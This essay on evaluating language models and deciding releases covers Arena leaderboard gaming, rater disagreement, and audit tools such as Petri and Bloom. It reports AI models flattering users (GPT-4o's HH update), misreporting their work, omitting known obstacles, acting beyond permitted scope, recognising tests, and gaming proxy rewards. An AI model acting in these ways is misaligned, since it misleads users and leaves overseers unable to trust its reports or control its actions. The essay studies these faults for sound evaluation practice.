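People following the same instructions still disagree about responses. The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Wen and colleagues had people judge programs, the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same program was only 0.63, even though every program was objectively right or wrong.

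Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some reflects real differences in what people want. Dunlap and colleagues analysed votes from Chatbot Arena and found that responses with humour and expressive emotion tended to win on writing prompts and lose on science and technical prompts. Careful reasoning mattered most for technical prompts. A test group whose mix of needs differs from that of the users can therefore pick the wrong model.

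Suppose 70% of engineers prefer a new model but 40% of other users do, and engineers make up 80% of the testers but 20% of the users. The new model would win 64% of the test comparisons, although 46% of users prefer it. Adding more testers from the same pool would make the misleading 64% look more certain.

A developer can avoid this by recruiting testers from each important group of users, asking them to bring their own prompts, and reporting each group's preference separately. An overall figure should weight the groups by their share of users. The developer can distinguish carelessness from a real difference in taste by showing each tester a few of the same pairs again on another day, with the order swapped. If two testers each repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, they probably want different things, and averaging their votes would hide the difference.

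### Crowd voting and how developers can game it

LMArena's Chatbot Arena collects blind preferences from the public. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people submit prompts to two randomly chosen anonymous models and pick the response they prefer. They choose both the prompt and the criteria, so this is vibe testing on a very large scale.

The site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale,

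P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes that are not ties, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%. Many places on the leaderboard can therefore depend on very slight preferences.

In April 2025, Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that ranked second on the leaderboard was different from the one people could download. Willison first reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick ranked second, then corrected himself because Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

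LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made clear it had customised this version for human preference. According to The Decoder (2025), the customised version's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and the standard version ranked only 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta answered that it experiments with many versions, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models. The Decoder quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

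The votes may have been honest, but voters liked one model and the leaderboard result appeared in the announcement of another. Readers of any such ranking should check that the exact version people voted for is the one being offered.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested many private versions on the site and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

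To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the advantage of private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

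In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also points out that the identical copies' scores have overlapping margins of error, and that any company may test several versions if there is capacity.

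LMArena's estimate is plausible for the effect of luck alone. A score from 3,000 votes in close contests has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good versions would on average score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, which is a little over LMArena's figure and far below 100. The overlapping margins don't rebut the criticism, though, because a company that can choose which result to publish benefits from this noise.

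New votes remove the luck, but not a real difference in how much voters like each version. LMArena regards finding the best version as a benefit of testing. That is reasonable if Arena voters want the same things as a model's eventual users, but the customised Llama 4 suggests that a developer can also gain votes through length and formatting. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with prompts from the site, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as its judge, so the result does not show how people would have voted.

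Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several members of the research team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena's influence depends on trust in its scores. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring the site to publish every score, including those of private versions.

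A team that uses blind comparisons to pick a winner from ten checkpoints can remove the same bias by comparing the winner with the old model again on new prompts.

### False alarms

Users can also report a decline that the evidence doesn't support. In the first half of 2023, many people complained that GPT-4 had got worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which seemed to confirm the complaints. They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version.

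Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. The model's default guess had changed, but there was no sign that it had lost an ability. The share of programs that ran without editing had also dropped, from 52% to 10%, but the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted programs with those marks as failures.

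The users did not necessarily imagine the decline. A change in the model's behavior can break a prompt that used to work, and formatting marks do stop a program that runs the model's output directly as code. But the published figures did not show that GPT-4 had become less capable. Peter Welinder of OpenAI suggested at the time that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily, a plausible explanation that nobody had tested.

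Chance alone will produce some sincere complaints about an unchanged model. If a model fails on 10% of requests, a person who makes ten requests a day has about a 1.3% chance of seeing four or more failures in one day. Among 100,000 such people, about 1,300 will see that many failures every day. Someone who reads about others' bad experiences online may remember their own failures and forget the successes.

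A complaint may be valid even if nobody can reproduce it, as Anthropic's staff found with the faults in Claude Code. The best protection is a record from before the complaint. A developer or a regular user can save perhaps 100 prompts with their responses, the model version and the settings. After a report of a decline, they can rerun the prompts, mix the old and new responses and have people compare them blind. If readers have no clear preference and the error counts are similar, a large decline on that kind of request is unlikely. The test could still miss a fault that affects only certain servers or long sessions, so it should copy the circumstances of the complaint as closely as possible.

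### From a complaint to a repeatable test

A vague complaint becomes testable once people agree on what to count. Suppose several testers say that a new support assistant talks down to them. The first step is to collect the conversations they are complaining about, at least ten if possible, along with some responses that the same testers found fine.

The team then names the trait and defines it precisely enough that two people would usually mark the same responses. "Condescending" is too vague. A better definition might be "explains something the customer has already shown they understand, or comments on the customer's feelings when they asked only for a fix." Including a few borderline cases with agreed verdicts makes the definition much easier to apply.

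Next, the team counts the trait in old and new responses to the same prompts. These should be new prompts, since the earlier examples were collected only because someone had noticed the trait in them. The people who count should not know which model wrote which response. Suppose they find the trait in 8 of the old model's 200 responses and 22 of the new model's. Both models show it on 2 prompts, so only the old model shows it on 6 and only the new model on 20. A sign test on these 26 prompts gives a p-value of about 0.009, which is good support for the complaint.

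A targeted evaluation then tests for the trait where it is most likely to appear. For this complaint, it might include customers who are angry, who describe three fixes they have already tried, or who use technical terms correctly. It should also include some beginners who welcome a basic explanation, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by never explaining anything. The result is useful for comparing versions, but it will overstate how often ordinary customers encounter the problem.

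People can't read thousands of responses for every checkpoint, so most teams eventually use a model as the judge. They first need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake, which they can find by having it score responses that people have already labelled. If it flags a share s of the truly condescending responses and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

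and therefore

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose s is 80% and f is 5%. If the true rates were 4% and 11%, the judge would report 8% and about 13%. The old model's rate would appear to be double its true value, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 7 points to about 5. The correction works only if the judge makes these mistakes equally often with both models, so the labelled sample should include many responses from each. It should also contain a few dozen clear examples of the trait, or the estimate of s will be very rough.

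### Discovering traits automatically

Sometimes testers agree that two models feel different but can't say how. Dunlap and colleagues built VibeCheck, a system that searches for the difference. They define a vibe as a scale on which two responses can differ, such as formal to friendly.

GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' responses and proposes such scales. Two cheaper models then judge which response is higher on each scale. They judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a judge whose verdict depends on the order counts as having seen no difference. The score for one pair is 1 if model A's response is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. Averaging over all the pairs gives

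separation = (sum of the scores) / (number of pairs)

VibeCheck drops a scale if the separation is close to zero or if the two judges rarely agree. It then searches for new differences in the pairs where the remaining scales don't show which model is which.

To check VibeCheck, the team ran it on answers by people and by GPT-3.5. An earlier project had recruited 200 annotators to describe how these answers differed. VibeCheck found most of what the annotators had found, including a lot about the model's style, but it missed GPT-3.5's most serious fault, which was that it sometimes made up facts. It also missed that GPT-3.5 took questions more literally than people did.

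Llama-3-70B did about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena despite lower scores on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck compared the models to help explain this and found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which Arena voters tended to prefer. Some of the differences are easy to confirm without a judge model. For example, Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often.

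The traits VibeCheck found were much better at identifying which model wrote a response than at predicting which response people preferred. Preference predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a ready-made list of ten common traits did as well. On mathematics problems that both models had solved, VibeCheck distinguished GPT-4o from Llama-405b 97% of the time and predicted preferences 73% of the time. However, those preferences came from judge models, which may be easier to predict than people.

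Dunlap and colleagues warn that a trait can correlate with preference without causing it. For example, people may prefer a response because it is accurate, and accurate responses may also seem more engaging. The inexpensive judge models also make many mistakes, and separate runs can produce different lists of traits. VibeCheck is therefore most useful for suggesting which traits to count, and the team still needs to confirm them on new responses.

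### Automated audits

Other tools have a model hold the conversations as well as judge them. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the tester writes a short description of a situation, such as a customer who is convinced that their doctor is poisoning them. An auditor model plays the user and invents any tools or files the situation needs. It can also go back and try a different approach if the first one doesn't work. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 traits, including deception and encouragement of delusions.

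Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models in 111 situations. The company has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's main advantage is speed. With it, Anthropic took about 15 minutes to repeat an experiment that had originally taken more than an afternoon to build.

Petri's scores are less precise than the long list of them might suggest. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic gives no figure for agreement between Petri's judge and people. It found signs that GPT-5 judged OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did, and it advises against using o4-mini as the only judge because that model underrates worrying transcripts. Anthropic therefore averaged the scores from five judges and recommends that users compare the judge's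 scores with their own reading of a small set of transcripts.

The simulated users are also not very lifelike. Their messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as real people's and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. A model might recognise such a conversation as a test, or might respond differently simply because the user is unusual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and new measures to make the simulations more realistic.

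Petri is meant for exploration. A tester who already has a definite complaint needs a measurement, which the companion tool Bloom is designed to provide (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a definition of the behaviour and, if available, example transcripts. One model works out what the definition covers, then writes many situations that might bring the behaviour out. Another model acts them out with the model under test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

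Gupta and colleagues compared judge models with their own labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts exactly as the people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. These figures are encouraging, but 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours leave only three or four for each. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate rates, because a judge that always scored two points too high would keep the same order but push many harmless transcripts over the threshold of 7.

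A further test used ten quirks, such as a tendency to form emotional bonds with users. For each quirk, the team gave a model hidden instructions to show it and checked whether Bloom could distinguish this version from the ordinary one. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten. The team read the transcripts for the exception, self-promotion, and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Instructed quirks are probably more obvious than the slight changes that fine-tuning causes, so Bloom may do worse when used to check a typical tester's complaint.

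The choice of model for the simulated user can also decide the outcome. For a quirk in which the model became increasingly enthusiastic, the average scores of the two versions differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 points when other models did. A team that used only GPT-5 might have dismissed a correct complaint. To compare two checkpoints fairly, the developer should use an identical Bloom configuration for both, repeat the run a few times, and read some low-scoring and high-scoring transcripts.

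### When a test becomes a reward

Once a team has a reliable score for condescension, it may want to subtract that score from the reward in the next training run. This will probably reduce condescension at first. But the score is a proxy, so the model can over-optimise it like any other reward. For example, it can lower the score by giving curt answers, skipping explanations that beginners need, or being condescending in ways the judge doesn't recognise.

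In a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, simple tests agreed with human verdicts before training almost as well as people agreed with one another. After the team used the simple tests as the reward, incorrect programs passed reviewers' tests more often, so passing them became weaker evidence that a program worked.

A team that trains on the condescension score should therefore keep a second test out of training, one that uses different prompts and human readers, or at least a different judge. It also needs to keep measuring what the first test ignores, such as whether beginners solved their problem. If the training score improves but readers in a blind test still feel the assistant talks down to them, the team should collect the new examples and revise its definition of condescension.

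## Deciding on release when the numbers and the testers disagree

Shortly before release, a model may score well on every evaluation while a few testers are still uneasy about it. The developer often has no time to measure what bothers them, so someone has to decide how much weight to give their unease. OpenAI faced this decision with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and two detailed accounts describe what it did.

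### The GPT-4o update

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For these updates, its teams often tested many small training changes separately, then evaluated a single model that combined them. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thinks that together they made the model more flattering, and that the new reward for thumbs-up ratings probably made the problem worse.

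Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article for *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, then ran A/B tests on some users with the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

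By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI tracks it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a fair reason, but people may also come back because the chatbot flatters them, and the return rate can't distinguish the two. The selection process probably added to the problem. If users like flattery, choosing the candidate model they like best will tend to select the one that flatters most.

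Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated language.

The two accounts conflict over how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some expert testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but mentioned only tone in their formal feedback.

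The difference matters because a team can test within days whether a model flatters people, but a manager can do little with a report that it seems "slightly off". OpenAI had an obvious interest in the milder version, but it published its account within a week, while memories were fresh. The newspaper's account came seven months later and relies partly on anonymous sources. However, three people described the Slack channel, and they are unlikely to have got such a specific detail wrong. At least some testers probably named the problem before the launch.

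OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although work on one had begun. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good evaluations and A/B results against a few experts' impressions. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

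Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored model was GG, the version from late March, and it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

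The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the reporting does not establish how many would have happened with a less flattering model. Still, the cases show why OpenAI could not treat a change in tone as minor. The company acknowledged that HH also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that it had not focused enough on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

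OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block one on qualitative evidence even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

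### How much an objection should count

OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers looks wrong in hindsight, but whether it was reasonable at the time depends on how often testers object to models that turn out to be fine.

Suppose 5% of candidates have a serious flaw. The evaluations pass 90% of sound candidates and 70% of flawed ones, and testers object to 10% of sound candidates and 60% of flawed ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the two kinds of evidence combine. Out of 10,000 candidates:

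| Result | Sound | Flawed | Share with a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Pass the evaluations | 8,550 | 350 | 3.9% |
| Pass, and testers do not object | 7,695 | 140 | 1.8% |
| Pass, but testers object | 855 | 210 | 19.7% |

Passing the evaluations barely lowers the risk that a candidate is flawed, because most flawed candidates also pass. If a tester objects to a passing candidate, the probability of a flaw rises about fivefold, but roughly four out of five such objections are false alarms. A manager may therefore correctly remember the last few objections as mistaken and still be wrong to ignore the next one.

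The same calculation works with odds, the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw:

odds of a flaw = (5/95) × (70/90) × (60/10) ≈ 0.25

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of about 20%. Multiplying the ratios assumes independence within each group, meaning that testers object to 60% of flawed candidates and 10% of sound ones whether or not the evaluations passed them. This may not hold. If testers and evaluations tend to miss the same subtle flaws, testers might object to only 45% of the flawed candidates that pass, and the risk after an objection would be about 16%. If testers are especially good at finding what the evaluations miss, they might object to 75%, and the risk would be about 23%. The objection is still informative in both cases.

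Several objections are stronger evidence than one only if the testers reached them separately. With the original rates, two fully independent objections would raise the risk to about 60%. Objections from colleagues who have discussed the model in the same Slack channel are much weaker evidence, so it is better to collect each tester's verdict before the testers talk to each other.

A good A/B test result is weaker evidence against the testers' concerns than it appears. Suppose users like flattery, so that 80% of flawed candidates win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of sound ones. For a candidate that has passed the evaluations, a win would then raise the risk of a flaw from 3.9% to 5.2%. OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to earn, so a good result was likely whether or not the model had become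 sycophantic.

The decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability of a flaw, H is the harm from releasing a flawed model and D is the cost of a delay long enough to find and fix the flaw, then it is worth delaying when

p × H > D

At a risk of 3.9%, delaying release is justified only if the harm would be more than 25 times the loss from the delay. At 19.7%, the harm would have to be only about five times the loss. If it would be ten times the loss, the developer should release a candidate that has passed if the testers' views are unknown, but hold it back if the testers object.

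In April 2025, OpenAI probably underestimated H. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it did not yet regard personal advice as a primary concern. The loss from a delay was probably modest, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o and would only have waited longer for some improvements. Given what the company knew then, it would have done better to delay the release for a week or so and look into the objection. The case for cancelling the update was much weaker.

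A developer can't know these rates precisely, and five updates in a year are far too few to estimate them. But it can record every objection before release and note later whether users found the same fault. After a few years, it could at least tell whether its testers raise false alarms closer to 10% or 50% of the time.

### OpenAI's promise and two later models

OpenAI had promised to block launches over bad behaviour, and on 28 September 2026 it announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October to do more difficult work in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went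 beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it told users about its work. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, she also said the model had improved on "laziness", or slacking off when a task gets difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A more persistent model may finish more benchmark tasks but also fail more often to stop and ask when it should, so a completion score alone could make the change look like an improvement with no downside.

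Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI would keep the same base model, look for the root cause of the deception and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI therefore gave up one fine-tuned version but kept the base model, which was the most expensive part of the work.

This decision fits the promise, which named deception as a reason to block a launch. But it was an easier case than the one in 2025, because the objection came from formal tests rather than from testers whose impressions contradicted the test results. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model over measured misbehaviour, but not whether it would do so over testers' impressions alone.

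GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks later, on 17 November, is closer to the original conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it and a cheaper model, Sol, as a large improvement. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points, and each task cost less than a third as much. OpenAI also claimed that it wrote cleaner code and that its documents "read less like AI".

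Many early testers had a different impression. The staff of Every, a 30-person company that gets access to new models before release, tried Astra on their own coding, writing and design work. The blogger thezvi quotes their verdict in a collection of reactions: "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2." They called it a step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon when asked to build something from start to finish. Nobody who tried it switched back to it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) also mentions complaints about unproductive loops and confusing responses. Stopping too early is almost the opposite of GPT-6.1's main fault. It could be a side effect of training a model to stay within its limits, but that is only a guess.

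Other users were enthusiastic. Thezvi thinks most of the feedback was negative, but quotes one person who had spent two months on a mathematics project with another model before Astra finished it, and others who praise Astra as a code reviewer or for solving very hard problems. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Astra ranked first at launch in a public vote on 3D designs and that, according to OpenAI, early users had to correct its code less. On GDPx, an outside benchmark, Astra's alignment score was four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. That is encouraging, given why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1.

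The favourable and unfavourable reports can both be accurate. People with a precise, difficult problem seem to have liked Astra, while people who wanted it to work out what they meant often did not. Thezvi suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. If so, high scores from model judges are weak evidence against the complaints.

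OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and one user quoted by thezvi did find Astra "basically unusable" until an update made it good. If those changes made the early reviews outdated, that applies to their praise as well as their criticism, and the released version had had less hands-on testing than the reviews suggest. But Altman also admitted in his launch announcement that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", so OpenAI apparently knew about the weakness and considered it acceptable.

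That may be a reasonable judgement about an irritating model, because a fault that users notice does more limited harm. People who find Astra tiresome can use something else, whereas people who enjoy flattery have no reason to leave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, has a section on "blocker deception", a less visible and more troubling fault. As quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card rates both new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A user who receives a report that leaves out the failed steps will probably think the work went well. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

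Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The fault in GPT-6.2 may well have been milder, but without comparable figures for the two models, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its good evaluation results harder to rely on. In the earlier arithmetic, if 85% of flawed candidates passed the evaluations instead of 70%, a pass would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.7%.

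OpenAI has kept its promise on serious, measured misbehaviour, but there is much weaker evidence that it treats problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch.

### Trusting the metrics or giving testers a veto

A developer who relies on metrics can apply the same test to every candidate and compare the results over time. This matters to the engineers, who may have spent months on a model and deserve a better reason for its rejection than a tester's unease. Metrics also make release decisions easier to review, because an auditor can rerun an evaluation, unlike a tester's informal session with the model.

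Testers also have personal tastes. Reviewers at Every found Astra worse at writing, while one programmer quoted by thezvi thought it wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models. They may want different things from a text, and neither necessarily represents the average user. A small team of experienced model designers could easily block a change that most people would welcome, particularly if they had shaped the old personality and were attached to it.

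A veto may also make testers more cautious, because a tester who will be blamed for a bad release but not for a needless delay has an incentive to object. Suppose they come to object to 80% of flawed candidates but also to 30% of sound ones. They now catch more flaws, but an objection to a passing candidate raises the risk that it is flawed to only about 10%, instead of 20%. The veto also stops nearly a third of all passing candidates, so managers would soon look for ways around it.

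However, someone has to anticipate a fault before there can be a metric for it. OpenAI's testers were reacting to a fault that its evaluations did not cover, so more metrics of the same kind would not have helped. The choice of metrics also has a commercial bias. Numbers such as daily returns matter to the business, everyone can see them on a chart, and they usually favour release. A tester with only an impression and no formal power will tend to lose the argument, as happened with HH.

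OpenAI points out that it had always taken hands-on testing seriously for high-level safety risks. If an expert who finds a way to misuse a model can delay a launch before anyone has measured how often the method works, it is hard to see why an expert who finds the model manipulative should have to wait for statistics.

With the illustrative rates used earlier, an absolute veto would lower the share of flawed models among those released from 3.9% to 1.8%, but it would also stop 12% of the candidates that passed, most of them sound. That is too many if stopping means cancelling the model, but may be acceptable if it means waiting a week. A temporary veto is therefore easier to justify. A tester could stop a launch for a fixed period by supplying the prompts and responses that caused concern, after which a named manager would have to decide whether to release the model and record the reasons.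 This would let testers act on an impression that nobody can yet quantify, without letting one person's taste decide the release.

### Between release and cancellation

A developer can use a short delay to run a test aimed at the objection, built like the one described for the condescending support assistant. Suppose this test catches 80% of models that have the flaw and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Of the 1,065 candidates in the table that passed the evaluations but drew an objection, it would flag 168 flawed and about 43 sound ones. A flagged candidate would have about an 80% chance of being flawed, so the developer could hold it back with some confidence. For an unflagged candidate, the risk would fall from 20% to about 5%, close to the risk before anyone objected.

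Even a rough test would probably have been useful in April 2025. The team could have given HH and the current version a few hundred mediocre plans, poems and opinions, then had people count the flattering replies without knowing which model wrote them. The test depends on the testers having named the right fault. If they had only said that HH felt off, the team would have spent the first days reading its responses to work out why.

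Opt-in trials, which OpenAI promised to use in some cases, let volunteers try a candidate model and comment on it. This gives the developer written complaints as well as ratings. Such complaints would have been valuable with HH, because the company's most vocal users disliked what the average A/B tester had enjoyed. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who know the product well, and people in a mental health crisis are unlikely to sign up and report that the model agrees with them too much. The experience with GPT-6.2 also suggests that developers stop changing the model before the trial ends, or have some of the volunteers come back to test the final version.

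In a gradual rollout, the developer releases the model to a small share of users, checks the results and then increases the share in steps. HH went from a small A/B test to everybody within two days. The size of the first step determines what the developer can detect. Suppose one user in 10,000 complains about flattery on a typical day with the old model, and the new model doubles this rate. Among 10,000 users, the developer would expect two complaints instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among a million users, which is only 1% of a service with 100 million daily users, it would expect about 200 instead of 100, a difference far too large to be chance.

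Monitoring during a rollout also has to look for the right harms. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Some harms develop over weeks of daily conversation, so a three-day pause at 1% would miss them. A gradual rollout also annoys the people who have to wait. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra only to certain business customers because of its hacking abilities, and that subscribers to the expensive Pro plan flooded the company's launch posts with complaints. Altman apologised, but the delay was short and the harm to subscribers was small.

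Finally, a developer can release a model and be ready to withdraw it. Rollback reduces the harm from a flaw by limiting how long people are exposed to it, which lowers H in the earlier formula and makes a quick release easier to justify. It can't undo what someone has already done on a chatbot's advice. To prepare for a rollback, the developer has to keep the old version working, know how long the switch takes and decide beforehand who can order it. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back even after deciding to, and the quick change to the system prompt was useful in the meantime.

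The old version also has to be good enough to return to, which GG arguably was not. A similar problem arose in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users found the new model cold. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud* reports that OpenAI gave paying customers access to earlier models again and promised to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Yet GPT-5 was less likely to validate users and better at pushing back against delusions, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

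Complaints had correctly exposed a fault in HH, but here they and commercial pressure pushed OpenAI back towards the behaviour it had been trying to reduce. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer that rolls back whenever ratings or usage fall may therefore restore a worse model. It is safer to roll back when a measure of a specific fault, such as the share of flattering replies in a daily blind sample, rises above a limit set before launch.
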